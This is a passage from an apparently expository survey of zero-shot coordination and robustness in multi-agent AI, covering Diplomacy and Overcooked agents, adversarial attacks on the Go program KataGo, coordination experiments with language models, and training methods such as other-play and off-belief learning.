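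Bakhtin and colleagues then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. The table ranks the 43 participants who played at least five games, using a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. BRBot learned only to do as well as possible against an imitation of human play.

| Program | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
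| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these margins. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

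DORA's low rank makes its result look worse than it was. Its 13% is within one standard error of an equal share, and the six people in its games averaged about 14.5% each. DORA lost very little against these people compared with the 12.1 points it lost against six copies of HumanDNVI-NPU. The people may have been easier opponents partly because they varied so much in skill. They also didn't know which player was the program, so they could not easily target it.

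### Overcooked and a partner who gets in the way

In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake usually helps the player, but in a game with shared rewards, a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that assumes perfect play gets a payoff of 3 if the person plays perfectly and 7 if the person errs. In the cooperative game, it gets 8 if the person plays perfectly but only 1 if the person errs.

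To test how much this matters, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. Some of the five kitchens are so narrow that the cooks easily block each other, and others require them to divide the work.

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together and split the recordings for each kitchen into two sets. They used one set to build an imitation of human play that served as a training partner, and the other to build a second imitation that stood in for people in the tests. They then compared three main kinds of agent: those trained with copies of themselves, with a population of other learning agents, or with the imitation partner.

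In simulation, the self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the imitation partner did much better.

In the comparison with real people, 60 participants each played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation partner did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), though smaller than in simulation.

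Carroll and colleagues watched the games and suggest some reasons for the self-play agents' difficulties. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it stood waiting while its human partner filled the bottom one. In another, the cooks had to move around a ring. The self-play and population agents usually played as if everyone would go in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, on a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding, like the British and French drivers if neither changed sides, until the person gave way.

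People did give way, however, and many learned an agent's habits during a game. The simulated stand-in could not, which may be why the loss was smaller with real people. Vulnerability is measured against the worst possible partner, but these participants were close to the opposite because they were trying to make the agent's fixed strategy work.

The imitation partner behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it may have helped by exposing the agent to more situations rather than by teaching it about people. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the population agents, which should also have been more robust, did no better than self-play.

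A wider range of training partners can still leave out what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that trained with a varied pool of partners but spoiled a person's tomato soups by adding onions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), however, reports that one of its four agents scored higher with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did.

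### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any person under normal conditions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker started from random play and practised against fixed copies of KataGo, first weaker versions and then stronger ones once it was winning often enough. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

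The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo used. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

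The researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The table shows how often this attacker beat the original KataGo, without the passing rule. At higher search settings, KataGo examines more continuations before each move.

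| KataGo's search setting, per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million a single move can take over an hour on good home equipment. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against a program trained to beat it.

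The attacker lost even to amateurs. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He could win even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The computer attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong Go programs it had never trained with.

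These results are consistent with the minimax theorem, whose guarantee applies to equilibrium strategies and, slightly weakened, to strategies close to equilibrium. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, KataGo averages 0.5 against a copy of itself. If the copy switched to the attacker's strategy, it would average 0.973 at the 4,096 setting, a gain of 0.473. Two copies of KataGo are therefore an epsilon-Nash equilibrium only if epsilon is at least 0.473. The largest possible gain is 0.5, so KataGo's guaranteed average score is no more than 0.027.

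Idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a program can practise only a tiny fraction of them. It can become extremely strong in the positions that tend to arise when it plays copies of itself, yet misjudge others.

### What a match record can establish

A match record, like a cross-play matrix, can give a lower bound on a strategy's vulnerability but not an upper bound. For example, enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before the attacks.

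The Pluribus trials had far fewer opponents. If one professional in a hundred knew how to beat Pluribus, a random group of 13 would include no such player about 88% of the time. Opponents also improve with experience. Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them after more games.

A match record is more useful as an estimate of the average payoff against similar opponents. Pluribus's win is reasonable evidence that it would also beat other professionals who had the same limited time to study it.

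DORA's results show how far such an average can be from the worst case. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained it on a two-player, zero-sum version of Diplomacy. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first, and averaged 78% after a correction for luck. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time.

Even a trained attacker may miss the best attack, so a defence that stops one attacker may still fail against another.

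### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, this training had stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games even with KataGo's search setting at only 32. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and the attacker won 47% of games with KataGo's search setting at 4,096.

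Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternative repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final defender could usually beat the eight earlier attackers it had trained against, but new attackers could still beat it.

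| Defender | New attacker | Defender's search setting | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack trained separately | 512 | 81% |

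In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot capture one in return because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. The other attacks were new versions of the ring attack. A person who knows how to stop one version can stop the others about as easily, but KataGo did not seem to learn a general defense. Training on one kind of ring helped it much less against rings of a different size or with different stones inside.

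The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. At high search settings, the new attackers won less often than the original attacker had against the undefended program. But training an attacker still took much less computation than training the defender. The separately trained ring attacker needed less than 5% as much as the program it beat.

These results describe the defences in 2024. The newest official KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May of that year. Wang and colleagues had earlier thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computation. KataGo had not reached that point, since the attack still won 56% of games against it at a high search setting.

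Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might have trouble recognising a large ring. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat that program too. They now consider self-play itself a likely cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar ones.

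## Experiments with language models in coordination games

Programs like DORA learned their habits from scratch by playing themselves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of human writing instead, and can play a new game from a written description without practising. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so they might share enough conventions to coordinate, as two drivers from the same country do.

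How well a language model coordinates depends on whether its partner is a copy of the same model, a different model or a person. Good results with one kind of partner have often failed to carry over to another. In this research, a model's self-play score is what it earns with a copy of itself, without any training in the game.

### A light with no agreed meaning

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested models in small cooperative games that each isolate one difficulty. In the game they studied most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice has four options:

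- End the game, which earns 1 point.
- Remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5 points.
- Turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free.
- Leave the light off, which is also free.

Bob then guesses the animal or stops. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and stopping earns half a point. The two players share every gain and loss.

Alice and Bob always get 10 if they agree on whether the light means "cat" or "dog". If they follow opposite conventions, they always lose 10, so Alice's vulnerability under either convention is 20. Removing the wall earns 5 with any Bob who names the animal he sees. This is the better choice for two strangers, because conventions picked at random would earn 0 on average.

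Hayler and colleagues used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what it has seen so far, then replies with one action. A code agent reads the rules and writes a short program that plays both roles, so the researchers can pair Alice from one program with Bob from another, as in a cross-play matrix. They told the code agents that their partners would be independently written programs, and warned them that incompatible conventions often cause failure.

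The table shows the code agents' average points in this game.

| Model | Alice and Bob from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

Gemini's programs worked perfectly with one another but lost points with other models' programs. Claude's programs usually clashed even with one another, although the middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model. No model averaged close to 5 with the others, although all of them could have earned 5 by removing the wall.

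Many of the programs were incompatible because they applied the same idea differently. They listed the animals alphabetically, cat before dog, and matched them to the two states of the light. Some put "on" first, so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others put "off" first, treating "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so a lit bulb meant a dog. Alphabetical order would also give different results in different languages, since the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

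Language model agents had similar trouble. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning for the light, but still turned it on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on" for a dog the natural convention and incorrectly guessed dog.

Text agents often failed even when both players were copies of the same model. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and ended with a loss in 53% of games. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points, because Alice usually removed the wall. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on almost every time, whichever animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so his guess is worth 0 points on average.

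Newer models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at its highest setting, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option.

### Two workable plans for crossing a bridge

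Some games require the players to take different roles instead of agreeing on a signal. In Hayler and colleagues' bridge game, two players start on the same side of a five-tile bridge and lose a point every turn until both are across. If both stay on the bridge for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. The players can cross safely if one goes ahead while the other steps on and off the first tile.

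Either player can cross first. One program might send player 1 first, while another sends player 2 first. Either plan works when the same program controls both players. But if the first program controls player 1 and the second controls player 2, both go and the bridge collapses. If the programs are swapped, both wait and neither crosses.

Grok's programs averaged −9 when each played both roles, and Gemini's averaged −10, so both models had found quick and safe plans. When their programs were paired with those of other models, Grok's average fell to −173 and Gemini's to −121. Incompatible roles can't explain all of this drop, because some partners were bad at the game even when they controlled both players. DeepSeek's programs averaged −598 in that setting, and Claude's averaged −293.

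### Labels that suggest the same convention

The same models coordinated almost perfectly when a game's labels pointed to a single convention. In a small card game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the second player responds to that choice. B is the safe choice and earns 8 points. Using A and C to signal the card earns 10 if both players agree on the code, but can earn nothing if they don't. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points, because most of them used A for card 1 and C for card 2.

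In another version of the game, only the reverse code, A for card 2 and C for card 1, earns 10 every time. Some programs found that code, while others kept to the obvious order. The average for different models fell to 6.48, less than the safe 8. The labels gave the models a shared convention in both versions, but in the second version the reverse code could earn more.

Text agents also did well in a game where one player shows a card to indicate which card in the partner's hand is the target. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played in mixed pairs and won at least 92% of games in each of four types of deal. Success depends on identifying which cards resemble each other, and the models identified the same resemblances that people do. The code agents did poorly in this game because they relied on arbitrary rules, such as rules based on a card's position.

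Models trained on similar text therefore share some conventions. In the cat-and-dog game, however, the text suggests several conventions, and the models did not reliably identify this ambiguity or choose the safe option.

Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid signals and roles that could equally well be reversed. Text agents from four models then removed the wall in every game, and all 16 combinations scored exactly 5. But the instruction can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, where players have time to work out a code, it cut the score of two Grok 4.1 Fast agents from about 96 to 50. It also depends on separate developers agreeing to use the same instruction, which is itself a form of coordination.

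### Copies in pairs and in teams

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of thirteen models play one-round games only with copies of itself. The players did not communicate but were told that they were all running the same model. The researchers scaled the players' combined payoff so that 1 is the best possible outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same strategy.

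This baseline can be easy to beat. In the driving game, the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest payoff is for each player to toss a coin, which gives them a combined payoff of 1 on average. Two drivers who keep left get 2, so they score 1 on the scale. They only need to share a habit to do this, not reason about each other.

In two-player games, the two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in almost every type of game. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types. The other eleven models were smaller (1 to 14 billion parameters) and made partial gains that varied widely between games. Several scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose different actions, because copies of the same model tended to make the same choice.

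A model's success with a copy of itself is not evidence that it can coordinate with strangers, because the copy has the same arbitrary habits, just as two drivers from the same country keep to the same side of the road. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro's programs never failed to coordinate with each other but lost points with other models' programs. A low score with a copy is more informative, because it shows that a model is inconsistent or can't separate the two roles.

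Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the order of the options so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination. Averaging over different orders removes the effect of a preference for any particular action. But if both copies see the same order, a tendency to choose the first option still makes them match.

The models performed much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, eight of the eleven smaller models scored below the baseline in the game that rewarded teams for making similar choices. One of the models tied for the best two-action score in that game, 0.13, scored −0.12 with three actions. Nearly all the other team scores were also below or close to 0. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of the cost, so the results don't show whether stronger models would have the same difficulty.

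### Models and people

People often coordinate with strangers by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same options stand out to language models. They reused 28 questions from a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and three co-authors, who had put them to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question asks players to try to choose the same time of the week from five options.

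The main test used seven models that anyone can download: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The agreement index is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices give an index of about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

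When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the mixed pool of seven models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed with one another more often. On the Nottingham questions, the three Llama models had an index of 2.50, compared with 2.18 for people and 2.14 for the two Qwen models. Each figure measures agreement within a single group, not how often a model would match a person.

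The difference matters a great deal in one question, which asks players to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. When the prompt recommended the option most different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place in Canada. Their index was then 2.86, almost the same as the human index, 2.88, but a model that chose Ontario would rarely have matched a person.

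Aharon and colleagues mixed recorded human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B to estimate how well people and a model would coordinate. On the Nottingham coordination questions, the mixture's index was about 1.31, which is 0.87 lower than the index for people alone.

The result for an actual pair of one person and one model must be lower still. If the mixture is half human, about a quarter of the random pairs drawn from it contain two people, a quarter contain two model answers and half contain one of each. Suppose the model's answers matched one another no more often than random choices would, which gives them an index of 1. The index for a person paired with the model, h, then satisfies

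0.25 × 2.18 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × h = 1.31,

so h is about 1.03. If the model's answers were more consistent than that, h would be lower. By this rough calculation, a person and GPT-oss-120B would have matched about as often as two people choosing at random, or less.

The prompt may explain part of this, because it described the model's partner as another language model, while the people expected a person. Aharon and colleagues also tried a prompt that placed both the model and a human partner in Nottingham. With that prompt, the mixture's index was 0.49 below that of people alone, instead of 0.87 below.

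A model did better with people in a bargaining game where the layout suggests a fair division. Two players each occupy a square on a board with disks of different values. For every disk, each player privately decides which of them should get it. If they agree, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers combined the models' decisions with recorded choices by university students.

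| First player | First player's total | Second player's total (a student) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| A rule that gives each disk to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 |

GPT-oss-120B raised both players' totals, whereas GPT-oss-20B earned the same amount for itself and left the student much worse off than another student would have. The larger model's choices were close to the nearest-player rule, which many students seem to have found natural. But the students had made their choices earlier, while playing with other people, so the test doesn't show how they would respond or adapt to a model.

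### When one partner defects

Most of these games last a single round, so players have no chance to react. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), pairs of models played 50 rounds. One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

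When prompted for only an action, without written reasoning, copies of Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with one another in every round. Copies of the smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time. The three larger models also kept cooperating when paired with each other, but each stopped when paired with Llama-3-8B.

The larger models' perfect record with their copies was therefore little help in predicting how they would do with the smaller one. But they limited their losses by defecting too. A model that kept cooperating with a constant defector would earn 0 a round, 3 less than with its copy. If it also defects, it earns 1, so it loses 2 instead of the 3 that would be measured as its vulnerability.

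The larger models no longer cooperated reliably when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the prompt. They still cooperated when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name, rescaled the payoffs, or deleted the statement that mutual defection was the equilibrium. In another game, where each player preferred a different meeting place, copies of a model almost always settled on the first player's favourite. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that the order in which the prompt listed the options could have influenced this choice.

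None of these experiments shows that the models were playing equilibrium strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair scores above Sinishaw and colleagues' baseline only by cooperating, which is not an equilibrium in a single round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested their four models on 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels. Play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B.

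Even those figures measure only how often the players chose each action, not whether an opponent could have predicted the next one. In matching pennies, a game like the penalty kick, the larger models often alternated between the two sides, which produces the equilibrium frequencies but is easy to predict. In some games, one player won every round even though the measured distance from equilibrium was zero.

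## Training methods that prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners

Hayler and colleagues needed only one extra instruction to make language models remove the wall in every round of the cat-and-dog game. Reinforcement-learning agents do not take written instructions, so researchers have to change their training partners or the payoff they train for. An agent prepared for one kind of partner can still fail with another, and each method suits a particular kind: one who trained the same way, one who resembles somebody in a varied population, one whose behaviour the agent can observe, or one who may be hostile.

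### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* proposed other-play in 2020 for partners who use the same training method but have no shared names for the options. The method relies on a game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel the actions, observations and situations without changing the rules or payoffs, such as swapping left and right in the driving game.

Self-play looks for two strategies, π₁ and π₂, that earn the most together. Other-play instead maximises

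average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where J is the expected shared payoff and φ(π₂) is player 2's strategy after the relabelling. In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every round of training, so the two cannot settle on a convention that depends on the labels.

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 when paired with a copy of itself. When agents from separate training runs are paired (cross-play), they have probably settled on different levers, so their average payoff is only 1/9, or about 0.11.

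The game's symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers but leave the tenth where it is. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability a, the other-play objective is

0.9a² + (1 − a)²/9.

The first term covers the case where both players pull the tenth lever. The second covers the case where both choose among the other nine, whose labels are shuffled, so their choices match one time in nine. The total is 0.11 when a is 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when a is 1. Other-play therefore chooses the tenth lever, and agents from separate runs earn 0.9 when paired.

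That lever is also the only one self-play would never choose, so an other-play agent earns nothing with a self-play agent. The other-play agent's vulnerability is 0 if S′ contains only other-play strategies and 0.9 if S′ contains every strategy. Other-play also can't help in the driving game, because no option stands out and every strategy earns one half after averaging over the swap.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. The 2020 experiments added other-play to an existing self-play algorithm, with and without an extra task in which the agent predicted whether each of its cards was playable. Each row of the table covers twelve agents, one for each combination of three random seeds and four network designs.

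| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play algorithm | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points and lowered the self-play score by only 0.04. The prediction task, which does not use symmetries, raised the cross-play score even more, and combining the two methods worked best.

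Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the cards played before any third lost life. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how well it would do with people.

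Other-play's shuffling of colours can't remove a convention that treats every colour alike. One other-play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are rearranged but misleads a partner who has learned a different convention. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs, while agents with larger networks learned more varied strategies. The designer also has to know the game's symmetries in advance.

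### When other-play has two answers

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found a more basic problem: other-play itself can have several incompatible solutions. In their example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. In each round, both get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

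Other-play agents pull a lever at random in the first round and score 0 on average. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again and average 0. Whether they plan to repeat or switch after a match, they earn 1 in the second round half the time, so their expected total is 0.5.

But if one agent repeats and the other switches, then whenever they match in the first round, they fail to match in the second, and their expected total is −0.5. The two plans score equally under other-play, and Treutlein and colleagues' training runs produced both. If each plan were equally likely, pairs of agents from different runs would average 0. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this could explain why other-play without the prediction task scored about 8 points lower in Hanabi cross-play than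 in self-play.

Treutlein and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a shared tie-breaker. Each designer trains up to 32 agents with other-play, scores them with the same function, and keeps the highest scorer. The function is a neural network with fixed random weights that turns a record of play into a number. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an exact version of this method is optimal when designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. In their experiments, the method came close to the best possible cross-play score.

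They still considered it unsatisfactory, because sharing a random scoring function amounts to agreeing on an arbitrary convention in advance. They proposed a stricter test in which designers may share the general idea of a method but not code, settings or random seeds.

Wolski and colleagues came closer to that test in August 2026, when they varied the code for other-play in Yokai. They found almost no loss between versions, but the 95% confidence intervals (4.75 to 4.94 points across versions, 4.61 to 5.17 within one) are consistent with a loss of a few tenths of a point. One team also produced all the versions, and separate teams working only from a description might differ more, for instance in which symmetries they include.

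### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning also assumes that the partner uses the same method, but it does not need a list of symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to stop agents from reading arbitrary meanings into one another's actions. During training, an agent interprets all past actions as if they came from a fixed strategy, π₀, and assumes everyone will use the new strategy, π₁, from then on.

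If π₀ chooses actions at random, an action reveals only its literal content. A hint that a card is green shows that the card is green, but the partner's choice to give that hint carries no further information.

In the cat-and-dog game, off-belief learning would make Bob treat Alice's light as random, so he would stop for half a point instead of guessing. Alice's best option would then be to remove the wall, which is worth 5.

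If Alice assumed that Bob would also act at random in the future, she would end the game for 1 point, because removing the wall would lose 5 points and Bob would still guess at random. Hu and colleagues describe avoiding this assumption as the main advantage over older methods that train an agent as a best response to a random partner. Those methods struggle to learn helpful actions that need the partner's cooperation.

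To choose an action a, the agent estimates its value Q(a). It imagines situations that fit what it has seen if π₀ produced the past actions, then averages the payoff from taking a and following π₁ afterwards. It picks each action with probability proportional to

exp(Q(a)/T),

where T is a small positive number that controls how random the choice is. Hu and colleagues prove that for any given π₀ and T there is exactly one resulting strategy. One can see why by working backwards. Because π₀ fixes Bob's beliefs, his last move has a definite best answer, and Alice's move then has one too. If two actions are equally good, the formula gives them equal probability, so there is no tie for separate runs to break differently.

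Designers can repeat the procedure with the new strategy as π₀. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. For example, if its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows of a reason against it. Repeating the procedure lets agents infer more from a partner's actions, and each level still has only one solution.

In Hanabi, level 1 agents scored 20.92 in self-play, about three points less than agents that use conventions. When Fukushima and Puphal also paired level 1 agents from five separate runs, the agents' plays failed only 1.2 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints implied, so they used almost no conventions with partners from other runs either. Later levels recover most of the lost points and can still cooperate well across runs, as Forkel and colleagues found at level 6. Hu and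 colleagues report that level 1 agents cooperated with an agent that imitates people better than earlier methods did, and that higher levels did better still.

A unique solution can still be a poor one, as in the lever game. Suppose player 2 pulls after player 1 without seeing player 1's choice. Player 2 treats that choice as random, so each of the nine levers with a reward of 1 is worth 0.1 and the last is worth 0.09. With a small T, player 2 spreads its choice over the nine, and player 1's best response is to do the same. The two earn about 0.11 on average, while other-play earns 0.9. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because at the next level player 2 expects player 1 to choose among the nine.

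### Training with a population

Many partners will not have trained with other-play or off-belief learning. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used fictitious co-play to prepare an agent for a wider range of partners. They trained several agents by self-play and saved copies at different points in training, then trained a new agent with these copies as partners. The early copies play badly, so the new agent also practices with less skilled partners.

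The saved partners no longer learn, so only the new agent adapts. It maximises its average payoff over the population, whereas vulnerability depends on the worst partner. Strouse and colleagues report that the agent scored significantly higher with new programs and with people than agents trained through self-play, through ordinary population training, or with a model that imitates people. Participants also strongly preferred it as a partner.

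This training is most useful when a game lasts long enough for the agent to learn its partner's habits. Suppose the driving game lasts 20 rounds, and half the training partners always keep left while the rest always keep right. An agent can start on the left and switch after the first round if its partner kept right. It earns 20 with partners who keep left and 19 with those who keep right, whereas a self-play agent that always keeps left earns 20 or 0.

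In a game with only one move, an agent cannot observe its partner before acting. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained with self-play partners in the lever game would choose among the nine levers that pay 1. If the population uses all nine equally, the agent earns 0.11 on average, and it never learns that the tenth lever could be useful because no training partner chooses it.

Lanctot and colleagues built a population one strategy at a time with a method called policy-space response oracles. It repeats these steps:

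1. Play the stored strategies against one another and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a probability for each stored strategy, for example by finding an equilibrium of the game in which players choose among them.
3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn with those probabilities, then add it to the store.

In the penalty kick, if the store starts with a kicker who always goes left, the method adds a goalkeeper who dives left, then a kicker who goes right, then a goalkeeper who dives right. The store then contains every strategy needed for the equilibrium. In the driving game, however, the best response to "always left" is "always left", so the method can stop without adding a driver who keeps right. The method only adds strategies that a player has a reason to switch to, and no driver has a reason to keep right while everyone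 else keeps left.

Even so, Lanctot and colleagues report that the method significantly reduced the losses that occur when separately trained agents play together in games like laser tag. In a competitive game with hidden information, it also learned strategies that exploited opponents without much risk. Starting from a varied set of strategies would help where best responses alone miss some conventions.

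An agent may not recognise a convention that its training population lacks. Suppose two players repeatedly choose between levers A, B and C, and earn a reward only when they pull the same one. If every training partner always pulls A or always pulls B, the agent can learn to try A first and switch to B for good if that fails. With a partner who always pulls C, it keeps pulling B and earns nothing. It never learned to try C because B always worked in training when A failed.

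### Partners who can adapt too

A training population can also lack partners that change their conventions. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that agents trained only with rigid partners learn to follow whatever convention the partner starts with, even if another would be better for both.

ConventionPlay starts with self-play agents that each follow one convention. It groups them by how well they do with one another, as measured in a cross-play matrix. It then trains a second set of agents, each with partners from only some of the groups, so that each can adapt to several conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both sets, so it has a reason to try a better convention and to give way if its partner doesn't follow.

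Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a repeated matching game, a game where players try to meet at one of six landmarks, and a manufacturing game called Task-Relay. The table compares fictitious co-play with the better-performing version of ConventionPlay when each convention had a different payoff. The scores are normalised returns averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

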